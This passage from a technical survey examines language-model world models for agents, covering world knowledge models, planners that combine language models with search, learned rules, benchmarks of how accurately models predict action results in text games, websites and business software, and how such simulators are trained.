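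Qiao and colleagues tested the WKM on three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The largest gain came with Mistral-7B on the 134 unseen ALFWorld test tasks, where the agent scored 76.87%. The strongest baseline, ETO, which trains an agent on pairs of better and worse runs, scored 71.43%, a difference of about seven tasks. In the other 14 comparisons, across models and environments, the WKM beat the best baseline by 1.1 to 3.2 points. On the unseen ALFWorld tasks, 29.85% of the agent's runs contained an invalid action, compared with 36.57% for ETO, and it took 18 steps on average instead of 22.

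Most of the benefit on unseen tasks came from the task knowledge. Removing the retrieval base lowered the score by only two tasks, to 75.37%, and using the retrieval base alone to choose actions gave a score of zero. The base holds steps from the training tasks, and its suggestions transfer poorly to new ones. On familiar tasks, however, it raised the score from 69.29% to 73.57%.

Task knowledge also helped a stronger agent, GPT-4, which Qiao and colleagues used without fine-tuning. Its score on the unseen tasks rose from 38.05% to 47.01% when it received advice written by the 7-billion-parameter knowledge model. They could not apply the retrieval base here because OpenAI's interface did not provide token probabilities. The much weaker model could help GPT-4 because it had learned from thousands of runs in this environment. These scores are now dated, since another system, discussed below,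 had reached 98% on ALFWorld by 2025.

When Qiao and colleagues retrained the agent to read the state summaries in its prompt, it did worse than with no state knowledge. They attribute this to the volume of extra text, so in their system the summaries steer the agent's choice only indirectly, through retrieval. The full system takes about 2.5 times as long to run as the agent alone, and it cannot revise its knowledge when the environment changes or an action fails.

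### Why its creators did not call it a world model

Qiao and colleagues did not call the WKM a world model because it could not yet work with search such as MCTS, a limitation they call temporary. They list learning to predict the world as future work. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the term less strictly and include the WKM in their overview of world models for language agents in *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning*. The survey *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) judges the value of a world model by the quality of the decisions it makes possible. By that measure the advice given to GPT-4 was valuable, but advice can improve decisions without predicting anything.

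So does the difference lie in what the model contains, in what it learned to output, or in how an agent uses it?

The training target is the easiest criterion to check. The knowledge model's training loss counts only the words of the task knowledge and the state summaries, so the model is not trained to predict the observations that also appear in the text. Each summary comes after the observation it describes, so it reports the result of an action the agent has already taken. DreamerV3, by contrast, does learn to predict observations. But the training target alone does not determine whether a model is a world model, because a prompted model such as GPT-4o can serve as one without any training on the environment's transitions.

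Qiao and colleagues cut expert runs into triplets of previous action, summary and next action. The same runs could equally well be cut into triplets of observation, action and next observation, so the difference does not lie in the raw experience either. The first format records what experts did next, while the second records what happened when someone took an action. Zhang and colleagues use the second format in a system called WorldEvolver. To predict the result of an action, it retrieves the five past transitions with the most similar actions and gives them to a language model.

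A more direct test is whether the component can take a state and an untried action and return a predicted next state. GPT-4o can do this when prompted, even if many of its predictions are wrong. The WKM cannot, because it has no input for a candidate action. Tree search needs such a prediction each time it adds a node, so the WKM could not supply the transitions for MCTS. But a search can also use commonsense for purposes other than predicting transitions, as one planner had already done the year before.

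### Commonsense as a starting belief

LLM-MCTS, by Lee and colleagues, is a planner for household tasks such as putting an apple in the fridge. It works in VirtualHome, a simulator of apartments with hundreds of movable objects. The language model, GPT-3.5, translates the instruction into a goal that a program can check, such as (apple, inside, fridge). The model also predicts where objects are and suggests actions.

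Lee and colleagues ask the model repeatedly where each object might be, and the answers form the planner's initial belief. Each simulation in the tree search starts by drawing one position for each object from this belief. If six of ten answers put the apple on the kitchen table, about six in ten simulations start with it there. The planner corrects the belief as the robot looks around. The model's suggested actions guide the search toward sensible branches.

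In the household tasks, the planner uses the simulator's rules to predict what happens when the robot opens the fridge. The language model supplies guesses and suggestions but never predicts the result of an action. Lee and colleagues treat transitions and observations as deterministic and known, and describe the transition function as "pre-defined by actions". Li and colleagues nevertheless list LLM-MCTS among text world models, which they define as transition functions.

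The table gives success rates in familiar apartments, for tasks with one object and for new combinations of two.

| Planner | One object | Two objects, new combination |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 choosing actions directly | 83.4% | 48.2% |
| LLM-MCTS | 91.4% | 72.6% |
| LLM-MCTS with all positions equally likely | 3.2% | 0% |
| LLM-MCTS without suggested actions | 0% | 0% |
| LLM-MCTS with every object's position known | 94.0% | 78.5% |

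The advantage of searching grows with the length of the task. For new combinations of three objects, LLM-MCTS succeeded 33.6% of the time and GPT-3.5 alone 5.4%. The search almost always failed when either of the language model's two contributions was removed, while knowing the objects' true positions added only a few percentage points. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model's commonsense about the world is good enough for practical purposes. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that GPT-3.5 guesses well enough where household objects are. It did not test whether the model knows what actions do, because the simulator's rules determined their effects.

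They also offer a theoretical reason for preferring a model plus search to a policy, based on how much information each has to contain. In the result they use, the expected error of a hypothesis h is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

training error + √( (|h| + ln(2/δ)) / 2m )

where |h| is the length of its description in bits and m is the number of training examples. A shorter description therefore gives a tighter guarantee.

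For air travel between n cities, a list of direct flights needs about n log n bits if each city has only a few routes. A policy needs the best next stop for every pair of current city and destination, which takes about n² log n bits. For 100 cities, the policy is about 100 times as long. The argument assumes that training examples are independent and that a language model learns roughly as these tables suggest, so it is more of a heuristic than a proof. It also ignores how much computation is needed. By the same count, a model of a household is shorter than a policy for it, yet the search made no progress there without the policy's suggestions.

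Lee and colleagues also tried the flight example. They asked GPT-3.5 either for a complete route or for the direct flights out of each city, which a standard search algorithm then combined into a route. The second method consistently produced more valid routes, and its advantage was larger for mid-sized cities. Here the language model does supply the transitions. "There is a direct flight from Oslo to Rome" is a stored fact, as is "eggs are usually in the fridge", but the flight fact also gives the result of an action (flying to Rome) in a particular state (being in Oslo). Stored text can only help predict transitions if it describes what actions require or change.

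### Rules learned from experience

Since 2025, several systems have collected that kind of text by letting an agent act and having a language model write down rules about what worked and what failed. The systems reuse these rules later and, unlike the WKM, can keep learning from failures. Whether the result is a world model depends on which component reads the rules.

In some systems, only the agent reads the stored knowledge. Steve-Evolving, a Minecraft agent described by Li and colleagues, turns each attempt into reusable skills and warnings about known mistakes, and adds both to the planner's prompt. It is a world knowledge model that updates itself, and it changes which actions the planner proposes without predicting their results.

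*Aligning Agentic World Models via Knowledgeable Experience Learning* (Ren, Yao, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) presents WorldMind, which is harder to classify. At each step, the agent outputs an action and a description of the state it predicts will follow. After the action, a language model checks whether the prediction contradicts what happened. If it does, another prompt produces a rule. For example, if the agent predicts that it will put an object down while it is still far from the table, the rule is that it must first walk to the table. WorldMind also extracts workflows from successful runs, which are similar to the WKM's task knowledge. For later decisions, it retrieves the two most relevant pieces of knowledge.

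WorldMind contains a world model, because its agent predicts the result of the action it has chosen. But the agent does not compare alternative actions. The prediction is mainly useful afterward, when it turns out to be wrong and leads to a new rule. During planning, the stored rules and workflows serve largely as advice.

Ren and colleagues tested WorldMind on two household benchmarks in which the agent sees images. With GPT-4.1-mini, success rose from 41.2% to 49.2% on EB-ALFRED and from 41.6% to 50.8% on EB-Habitat. They attribute the larger gains in full task success to the rules from prediction errors, but their ablation suggests otherwise. It covered two language models on both benchmarks, and in all four cases workflows alone gave a higher success rate than rules alone. In one case, rules alone did worse than no stored knowledge. Using rules and workflows together gave the highest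 success rate in all four cases.

The rules prevented some failures, but often the agent ran out of time instead. On EB-Habitat with GPT-3.5, failures from invalid actions fell from 105 to 67, while runs that ran out of time rose from 4 to 30. When a rule stops the agent from putting an object down, the agent still has to work out what to do instead.

Another test shows that storing experience does not always help. On three groups of EB-ALFRED tasks, the agent met 45.0% of goal conditions with WorldMind's prompts and no memory. This fell to 36.0% when the prompt included raw records of successful runs, and to 33.9% with WorldMind's rules and workflows but without the check for real contradictions. The full system reached 58.9%. A standard agent without WorldMind's prompts averaged 54.7% on the same tasks, so much of the full system's gain over the no-memory version only made up for the drop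 caused by the prompts.

Stored text has the advantage that other models can read it. GPT-4.1-mini scored 54.2% on EB-Habitat with knowledge collected by GPT-3.5 and 50.8% with knowledge it collected itself.

*Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025) describes an agent that keeps a rulebook about how a game works and a separate playbook of strategy. Before each move, a language model uses the rulebook to predict the next state and reward for every available action. The playbook helps it judge how promising a state is. This makes the rulebook part of a world model and the playbook a source of advice. The agent starts without knowing the rules, and it reached success rates of 97% in Frozen Lake, 84% in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and 54% in Minesweeper.

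In Minesweeper, an untrained version of the same language model had a success rate of only 26%, even when it had the true rules. That comparison overstates the benefit of the learned rulebook, because Wang and colleagues also trained the language model's weights on the outcomes of its games. A fairer comparison is with a version of their agent that trained without a rulebook. Its success rate in Minesweeper stayed low throughout training.

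WorldEvolver goes further toward pure prediction. It writes rules when its predictions fail and adds them, with retrieved raw transitions, to the prompt of the language model that predicts the next observation. With the open model Gemma-4-26B on ALFWorld, the share of predictions that exactly matched the real observation rose from 3.6% to 52.9%, but the agent's success rate rose only from 23.9% to 26.1%. Most of the gain in exact matches came from the raw transitions, which alone raised the share to 47.2%, compared with 7.5% for the rules alone. Raw experience therefore improved predictions here, although it hurt the agent when given as advice in WorldMind's test. The two tests used different environments and models, so the contrast is only suggestive.

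*Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (2026) also uses learned rules for prediction. The rules are executable, and when the system ranks a language model's predicted next states, it lowers the scores of those that break the rules.

*WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) most directly tests the content of a model against its use. The system extracts rules from experience, such as that making a tool fails without a table nearby, and turns them into short programs. A language model predicts whether a proposed action will succeed, and the programs override it when they disagree. If the final prediction is failure, the agent gets an explanation and proposes another action. The system reached a 98% success rate on ALFWorld after four rounds of learning.

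Zhou and colleagues also ran it in Mars, a two-dimensional game like Minecraft whose designers changed some of the usual rules. For example, cows may shoot arrows. There they moved the same kind of rules between the agent and the world model. The reward mostly counts achievements, and the score gives extra weight to rare ones.

| Where the rules go | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No rules, no world model | 3.6 | 4.0% |
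| No rules, language model as world model | 3.8 | 4.1% |
| Rules in the agent's prompt, no world model | 5.5 | 7.4% |
| Rules in the world model | 6.7 | 15.3% |
| Rules in both | 6.3 | 13.1% |

An unaided language model was almost useless as a world model in this game, where commonsense is often wrong. The rules helped both in the agent's prompt, where they serve as advice about what to do, and in the world model, where they help predict the result of an action. They helped more in the world model. The same rules can therefore belong to a world knowledge model or a world model, depending on how they are used. DreamerV3 averaged a reward of 7.9 in the same worlds, but it trained for a million steps in each, while WALL-E 2.0 used 5,600.

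The comparison between prompt and world model changes both whether the rules are used to predict and whether they are enforced. A program that overrides the language model's prediction enforces rules that the model could miss in its prompt. Some of the difference between 5.5 and 6.7 may therefore come from enforcing the rules rather than using them to predict.

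## How accurately language models predict the result of an action

The unusual rules of Mars could explain why an unaided language model failed there. A broader claim is that language models predict the results of actions poorly even in ordinary settings. *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?* (Wang, Todd and colleagues, 2024) provided the main evidence for this claim. It tested GPT-4 on everyday tasks in text games and concluded that the model was still "an unreliable world simulator". Other researchers have since tested newer models, trained small ones on transitions, and moved from games to websites and business software. Their results contradict the claim in some settings and support it in others, depending largely on what information the model has.

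### GPT-4 in 31 text games

Wang and colleagues built a dataset from ByteSized32, a collection of short text games that each illustrate one scientific or commonsense concept. For each game, they recorded the steps of a winning run and every valid action that departed from it by at most one step. The dataset, ByteSized32-State-Prediction, has 76,369 transitions from 31 games. Each state is a structured list of about ten objects, with properties such as temperature and relations such as a cup being in a sink.

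Suppose the player turns on that sink. The action directly changes one property, whether the sink is on. The game's rules then fill the cup with water. Wang and colleagues call the first change an *action-driven transition* and the second an *environment-driven transition*. A simulator has to predict both and leave the unrelated stove unchanged.

The test used a sample of 2,954 transitions, with up to ten that changed the state and ten that did not for each action verb. GPT-4 saw the true current state and one or two worked examples, usually along with the game's rules. It predicted the two kinds of change separately and, in another condition, together. The table gives its best accuracy in each case across settings that differed in who wrote the rules (people or GPT-4) and in whether GPT-4 had to output the whole next state or only the changes.

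| Transitions | Both kinds at once | Action-driven | Environment-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| State changes, rules given | 59.9% | 77.1% | 49.7% |
| State changes, no rules | 54.1% | 70.8% | 24.4% |
| State stays the same, rules given | 73.9% | 90.2% | 93.8% |
| State stays the same, no rules | 70.4% | 84.6% | 91.7% |

Without the game's rules, accuracy fell by six points on action-driven changes and by half on environment-driven changes. General knowledge is enough to guess that turning on a sink leaves it on, but not how many degrees a stove heats its contents at each step, because the game's designer chose that number.

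Even with the rules, GPT-4 got half of the environment-driven changes wrong. It handled most simple true-or-false properties well, and its errors mainly involved properties that require arithmetic (a temperature), common sense (a camera's aperture or focus) or scientific knowledge (whether a device is on). When it predicted action-driven and environment-driven changes together, it tended to update only the properties that the action changed directly. It left the rest unchanged, including properties it got right when it predicted the environment-driven changes separately. In the sink example, it would predict that the tap is running but the cup below it is still empty.

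The answer format may have made the arithmetic harder, because GPT-4 had to reply with only structured data and could not work out a temperature in writing before stating it. Newer models that reason before they answer would be less affected.

A planner also needs to know how the task is going. GPT-4 correctly predicted the score and whether the game was over or won in 92.1% of cases when given rules that GPT-4 had written from the game's code, 81.8% when given rules written by people, and 61.5% when given no rules.

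Wang and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with four of the paper's authors, who reached 80% accuracy against GPT-4's 49%. They used the five games in which GPT-4 had done worst on action-driven changes and picked transitions so that GPT-4 would be right about half the time wherever possible. The 49% is therefore largely a product of the sampling, and the gap does not carry over to the other 26 games. The 80% is more informative because it shows that a careful reader who knew the games could predict most of these changes from the written rules. In a game about clean energy, though, the four people reached only 50%.

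### From one step to ten

Wang and colleagues' best-known argument is that a simulator with modest one-step accuracy has limited practical use. If each step is right with probability 0.599, ten steps in a row are all right with probability 0.599¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This is an extrapolation, because they tested only single predictions, each starting from the true previous state.

The calculation is correct if errors are independent and equally likely at every step, but GPT-4's errors were concentrated in certain games. In the human comparison, it predicted none of the sampled transitions correctly in a game about taking a photo, but 60% in one about bath temperature. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model is right 95% of the time per step in half of the games and 24.8% of the time in the other half. Its average accuracy is still 59.9%, but about 30% of its ten-step rollouts contain no errors,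 nearly all of them in the easier games. If errors within each game are independent, uneven accuracy across games always produces more error-free rollouts than uniform accuracy with the same average.

The calculation also assumes that every step changes the state, but this assumption matters less. GPT-4's best accuracy on transitions that leave the state unchanged is 73.9%, and even at that rate only about 5% of ten-step rollouts would contain no errors.

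A more important assumption is that any error ruins the rollout, which is not always true. A plan for filling the cup still works if the model gets the stove's temperature wrong. But errors can also make later errors more likely, because the next prediction starts from a state that the game could never have produced, and accuracy may fall below its one-step level. The simulation lemma bounds the worst case but does not show which effect is larger in practice. To find out, researchers have to feed a model its own predictions and test whether the resulting plans work.

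### Small models trained on transitions

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Word to World*, after measuring accuracy on single steps. They used five environments, including ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and the shop WebShop from earlier sections. The other two are TextWorld, which generates text adventures with rooms, doors and keys, and StableToolBench, in which the model simulates an online service. Given the service's documentation and a request, the model must produce the reply.

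For the first four, they recorded runs by GPT-4o and kept both the failures and the successes. They then fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict the environment's next response and whether the task was complete, given the history and the latest action. They compared these with much larger models that they only prompted, with either zero or three examples. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the recorded response exactly.

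| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | Consistency ratio, fine-tuned | Training data before accuracy leveled off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 77.0% | 99.9% | 0.96 | about 20,000 runs |
| ScienceWorld | 73.1% | 98.6% | 0.91 | about 20,000 runs |
| TextWorld | 49.1% | 70.6% | 0.92 | about 20,000 runs |
| WebShop | 56.7% | 79.1% | 0.67 | about 70,000 runs |
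| StableToolBench | 0% | 48.9% | not measured | still rising at 160,000 requests |

The fine-tuned Llama model scored within two points of Qwen in every environment. A model with 7 billion parameters can learn the transitions of a simulated household almost perfectly. A model with 1.5 billion parameters was enough to learn most of the dynamics of the three structured environments, but in WebShop and StableToolBench accuracy kept rising with model size.

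The 99.9% accuracy depends on information that an agent would not have. In ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, Li and colleagues gave the world model a full description of the starting state. In one ALFWorld kitchen, the description lists a mug inside a closed cabinet. The agent can discover the mug only by opening the cabinet, but the model can look it up in its prompt. This is a fair test of knowledge of transitions because it removes uncertainty about the current state. But an agent in an unfamiliar kitchen could not supply this description, so its world model would have to guess where the mug is.

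The other three environments came without such a description and have the three lowest scores. Some of their difficulty has little to do with dynamics. For example, one StableToolBench request is for the bank codes of Japan. The real service returned a long list of actual banks, while the fine-tuned model returned a list in the right format but with invented banks and codes such as 01234567. The model would have needed the service's database to predict the reply.

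Li and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorized particular rooms by testing the ALFWorld model on new layouts and on types of room that it had not seen in training. Agents succeeded about as often inside the world model as in the real environment, so the model had learned something general about how these households work. Except in StableToolBench, a model trained jointly on 1,000 runs from each of several environments learned faster and usually ended up more accurate than separately trained models, especially in TextWorld and WebShop.

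### What exact match counts as an error

Exact match penalizes prompted models for their wording, so the comparison with them is less one-sided than it looks. With no examples, GPT-5 scored 35.1% at prediction on ALFWorld, below the 45.2% of GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and older model. As agents in ALFWorld, however, GPT-5 completed 91% of the tasks and GPT-4o-mini 7.7%. GPT-5 is therefore unlikely to understand the household less well than GPT-4o-mini, although acting and predicting are different abilities.

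With three examples in the prompt, GPT-5's score rose to 67.1%. On ScienceWorld it rose from 13.1% to 49.4%, and on TextWorld from 9.2% to 44.3%. Li and colleagues do not explain these increases. Three examples are too few to teach a model how fridges and drawers behave, but they are enough to show how an environment's output is worded. In ALFWorld, the output for a move is "You arrive at bed 1", followed by a list of what is on the bed. A model that writes "You walk over to the bed and find two pillows" scores zero, even if it predicted the right state.

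WorldEvolver's ALFWorld results fit this explanation. Raw past transitions raised its exact-match score far more than written rules did, and only the raw transitions contain the environment's exact phrasing.

The gap between 35% and 67% probably reflects both phrasing and ALFWorld's own conventions, neither of which has much to do with understanding households. For example, ALFWorld accepts the command "take pillow 1 from bed 1" but returns "Nothing happens" for "pick up pillow 1". This rule is arbitrary, but it is part of the environment's transition function, and a model could learn it from an example. It is unknown how much of the remaining gap to 99.9% has the same causes.

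Fine-tuning removes most of this problem when the phrasing is regular, but even a fine-tuned model loses points when the phrasing varies. In one TextWorld run, the agent examined a door. The model predicted that the door "looks well-built", but the game's description was "it is what it is, a wooden door". Li and colleagues therefore treat exact match on TextWorld as a lower bound on accuracy.

A more lenient score can instead give credit for wrong predictions. The fine-tuned Qwen model scored 79% for word overlap on StableToolBench, but a correctly formatted list of invented banks can share many words with the real one. In a later survey by some of the same researchers, Li and colleagues note that a predicted shop page can be close to the real one in wording and meaning but leave out the product the agent is looking for. A page with quite different wording that includes the product would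 lead the agent to the right action. The same issue affects training, since methods such as RLVR-World use exact match as a reward in text games.

### From single steps to whole runs

The consistency ratio avoids the wording problem by testing whether plans made in a world model work in the real environment. An agent first attempts a task using the world model's predicted responses. Its actions are then replayed in the real environment, and the ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the agent's success rate when it acts there directly. In ALFWorld, seven agents averaged 61.5% success when acting directly and 59.2% when replaying actions chosen inside the Qwen world model, a ratio of 0.96. With the Llama world model, the ratios in the four environments were 0.98, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.76.

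One of the TextWorld tasks takes nine actions. If we multiply the one-step accuracies, as Wang and colleagues did, 70.6% accuracy per step would leave about 4% of such runs free of errors, yet the consistency ratio in TextWorld was 0.92. A WebShop run that Li and colleagues print takes seven actions. At 79.1% per step, about 19% of such runs would be error-free, but the ratio was 0.67. In both environments, far more plans worked than this calculation suggests, because many of the recorded errors did not matter.

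TextWorld is weak evidence for this, however. The instruction in the printed example lists every step: open the trunk, take the key, unlock the door, go east, and so on. An agent that follows the list can succeed even if the world model describes the rooms badly. Nearly every agent completed nearly every TextWorld task when it acted directly.

One-step accuracy was higher on WebShop than on TextWorld, but the consistency ratio was much lower. In the printed run, the agent searches for a product, clicks on one, and then selects a size and a color. Selecting a size returns almost the same page, so a model can get that step right by copying. It cannot copy the list of search results, which is harder to predict and more important because it determines what the agent can buy. An average over all steps hides this difference. When Li and colleagues started the rollouts with real search results,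 the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1.

The ratio compares overall success rates, so failures that a world model causes on some tasks could be offset by accidental successes on others. GPT-4.1's ratio of 1.07 in ScienceWorld therefore does not mean that the world model was better than the real environment. The ratio is also unstable for agents that rarely succeed. In WebShop, GPT-4o-mini completed 6% of tasks directly and 1% through the Qwen world model, for a ratio of 0.16.

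Another reason weak agents had lower ratios is that all the training runs came from GPT-4o, and weaker agents try things that GPT-4o would not. Li and colleagues trained another ScienceWorld model on 4,000 runs split equally among four agents and compared it with one trained on 4,000 runs by GPT-4o alone. With the mixed data, the ratio for GPT-4o-mini, which was not one of the four, rose from 0.49 to 0.81, while the average for the four fell from 0.81 to 0.79. Language world models, like Dreamer and other learned models, are thus most reliable for behavior similar to that in their training data. This matters for search because a planner that tries many actions will often try ones that a competent agent would not.

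### Procedures in real software

A few thousand runs in a simulated household cover most of what can happen there. Desktop programs and websites vary far more. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on their knowledge of these programs and websites, without further training.

In the first test, a model saw a web page and an action, and had to pick the next page from two options. The wrong option was the most similar page from the same run. The three models chose correctly in 77%, 81% and 86% of 100 cases. Guessing would give 50%, and recognizing the right page is easier than writing it, so these scores are less impressive than they look next to GPT-4's 59.9%. If a model knows the answer in some cases and guesses in the others, a score of 86% means it knows the answer in 72% of cases, and a score of 77% means it knows it in 54%.

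In the second test, the models wrote a complete plan for a task, such as inserting an image into a document. Another language model judged whether the plan agreed with a tutorial for that software. The models' plans agreed with the tutorial 50%, 55% and 65% of the time. When the models could read retrieved tutorials before planning, these rates rose to 90%, 85% and 95%.

Mei and colleagues conclude that language models predict well over short horizons and poorly over long ones. In their survey, Li and colleagues take the contrast between the two tests as a sign that errors compound rapidly. The experiment does not support that reading very well, because the plans were lists of actions and no model had to predict a state and then build on its own prediction. The two tests also differ in more than length, since one offers two options and the other requires a free answer.

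The effect of the tutorials suggests instead that the models lacked knowledge of the particular program. A model may have general knowledge about documents and images without having learned which menu contains a command. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 40 tasks and the judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was one of the models under test. The judge also checked whether each plan used the tutorial's names for buttons and menus, which favors plans written with the tutorial and can penalize other routes that work.

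Mei and colleagues then measured whether the same information helps an agent. Their system, R-WoM, retrieves tutorials for the task and puts them in the prompt of a language model, which predicts a few steps ahead for each candidate action. The model ranks the predicted outcomes, and the agent takes the action with the best one. The table shows success rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 87 desktop tasks from OSWorld and 113 website tasks from WebArena.

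| Method | OSWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 28.5% | 28.9% |
| Agent reads tutorials | 27.8% | 32.8% |
| World model without tutorials | 31.2% | 31.9% |
| World model with tutorials (R-WoM) | 38.5% | 34.6% |

On desktop tasks, tutorials helped only when the world model used them, much as rules in WALL-E 2.0 helped more in the world model than in the agent's prompt. On websites, most of the gain came from letting the agent read the tutorials. R-WoM also differs from the version without tutorials in how it imagines and ranks outcomes, so the tutorials may not account for all of the improvement from 31.2% to 38.5%. But success rose further when people picked the most relevant tutorial for each task, which is good evidence that the content matters. Imagining up to about three steps ahead was useful with tutorials, while success stopped improving after about two steps without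 them.

### Side effects of rules the model cannot see

*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on the rules that an organization adds to software for its own use. Tutorials exist for most popular software, but they do not describe these rules. The test environment runs on ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage equipment, support requests and staff accounts. The environment contains more than 4,000 business rules and 55 automated workflows.

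In one example, an agent assigns a laptop or other asset to a user, and the system replies that the assignment succeeded. But the user now has more than three assets, so a workflow lowers the user's security clearance by one level. This triggers a second workflow, which takes away any asset that requires a higher clearance than the user still has. In Wang and colleagues' terms, the assignment is action-driven, and the later changes, which the agent does not see, are environment-driven.

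Gupta and colleagues gave three models a sequence of one to five actions and asked them to list every resulting database change, including the table, the field, and the old and new values. The prompt described the tables and the available actions but not the rules. To score the overlap between the prediction and the system's log, they divided the number of changes that appear in both by the number that appear in either. If a model predicts 10 changes, 5 of them correctly, and the log contains 20, the overlap is 5/25, or 20%.

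The average overlap was 18% for GPT-5.1 and 22% for both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models predicted the complete set of changes correctly in only 5% to 9% of cases. Predicting the complete set is very hard because a single update to a record can produce 88 logged changes in four tables. Overlap was above 50% for managing user accounts, but results were poor for catalogs and knowledge bases.

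These failures affect what agents do. In a separate set of 50 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the goal in 32% of tasks, but reached it without breaking a stated constraint in only 4%. When it could read a log of the database changes after each action, these figures rose to 58% and 30%, which means it still broke a constraint in about half of the tasks it completed.

Gupta and colleagues call the problem "dynamics blindness" and argue that language models do not simulate the system at all, but their evidence does not establish this. No expert could predict that a fourth asset lowers a user's clearance without having seen the rule, because another company could have written a different one. A test would have to give the models the rules to show whether they fail because they lack information or because they reason poorly.

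*Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (Sethumadhavan Nair, Bechard and colleagues, 2026) did so with newer models. Its benchmark, CascadeBench, uses invented tables that no model could remember from training, and its score excludes bookkeeping entries such as timestamps. The table gives the overlap when a model has no rules, has to look them up in the system, or has the relevant ones in its prompt.

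| Model | No rules | Model looks up rules | Rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.9% | 32.0% | 40.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.3% | 29.7% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5 | 9.8% | 32.1% | 41.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.4% | 31.2% | 41.4% |

The rules roughly quadrupled the overlap for every model, so most of what the models got right depended on them, but an overlap of 40% is still low. The overlap was about 60% when only the table and field had to match, and wrong values account for the difference. The hardest cases were those where several rules conflict and the result depends on the order in which the platform runs them, which the rules do not fully show. Even so, some of the gap seems to come from a failure to follow chains of rules. GPT-4 had similar difficulty in the text games, where it got half of the environment-driven changes wrong even when given the rules.

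Training solved this problem in ALFWorld but not in business software. Sethumadhavan Nair and colleagues fine-tuned three open models on transitions from 64 simulated companies. With the rules in the prompt, Gemma-4-31B reached an overlap of 91.6% on test cases similar to its training data, but only 41.3% on CascadeBench, which has unfamiliar tables and rules. It had scored 38.0% there before training. One of the other models improved more, from 40.4% to 50.9%. The ALFWorld model also faced new rooms, but opening a drawer has the same effect in every room. In business software, the same action can have different effects at different companies.

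An agent may not have permission to read a system's rules. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that works out rules partly by experiment. It edits a record, looks for changes it did not make, and writes down a rule, for example that rejecting an approval sets its sequence number to 99. A language model then uses the written rules to predict the effects of new actions. The overlap between the predicted and true side effects was 90% with Gemma-4-31B, 79% with Qwen-3.6-27B and 76% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An agent that looked up the rules again for every question scored 7 to 9 points lower.

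These are the best results for business software so far, but the system was small, with nine tables and 25 rules, each of which always had the same effect. The agent could also read the rule definitions while it experimented, so the results do not show how well experiments would work alone. Mishra and colleagues then changed the rules without telling the agent. With all three models, the agent corrected a changed rule and found a new one, but it never dropped a rule that had been switched off and kept predicting its effect.

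### The version of the claim that survives

Language models can learn to predict the results of actions well. A small model can learn a stable, well-described environment almost perfectly from a few tens of thousands of runs. It is partly true that prompted models predict poorly, but the usual scores count differences in phrasing as well as errors about the world, which makes these models look worse than they are.

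Language models most clearly fail to predict the result of an action when it depends on facts or rules they have never seen, such as what a closed cabinet contains, which products a search will return, or what a company's software does after an assignment. Stronger models will not overcome this by reasoning alone, since the same action can have different results in two systems that look alike. They may become much better at following long chains of rules that they can read, so the figures for GPT-4, or even Claude Opus 4.6, should not be treated as an upper limit. But they will still need to get the missing facts from documentation, training data or the agent's own experiments.

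## Training language models to simulate environments

Training a language model on recorded transitions can teach it many of the facts and conventions that it lacks when it is only prompted. This turns a general model into a dedicated world model, which agents can plan with or practice in. Its designers must decide what the model should output before training starts.

### Full states and changes

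Suppose an agent is on a page of an online shop and clicks "Add to cart". The world model can receive the page as an accessibility tree, a text outline of its headings, buttons and links that browsers also provide to screen readers. A model that predicts the full next state writes out the whole new page:

```
heading "Blue mug"
text "$12.00"
button "Add to cart"
link "Cart (1)"
```

Only the last line is new, since the link used to be "Cart (0)". A model that predicts just the change writes one line:

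```
link "Cart (0)" → link "Cart (1)"
```

Either target can take other forms. The change might be written in plain text as "The cart now contains one mug", or in a structured record as an item count that goes from 0 to 1. Plain text is easy for a language model to write, but the model can also easily leave things out, while a program can check a record or a tree item by item.

Real web pages run to thousands of tokens, but a click usually changes only a few elements. In their survey, Li and colleagues therefore recommend predicting changes for web pages and full states for text games and code, where the output is short and each prediction must serve as the starting point for the next. The DynaWeb system combines the two approaches. Its model describes the change in words, and the system applies it to the old accessibility tree to produce the new one. Without such a step, short descriptions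 work poorly for long plans. Li and colleagues report that in tests of the web agent WebDreamer, descriptions of changes were about as useful as full pages for judging the next action, but their quality fell fastest as plans got longer.

Both targets can miss changes that the agent does not see. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which may produce no output in a terminal. The correct prediction for that step is an empty line, but a later listing of the folder must omit the file. To predict that listing, the world model needs the history of actions as well as the latest observation.

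### Learning from recorded transitions

The basic training method is supervised learning, in which the model learns to reproduce the recorded next state. Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *WebWorld*, minimize

loss = − Σₜ log P(sₜ₊₁ | I, s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ)

where I is the instruction and the sum runs over the steps of a recorded run. This is ordinary next-token prediction, except that the loss counts only the tokens of the states. The nearly perfect household models in *From Word to World* came from this kind of training.

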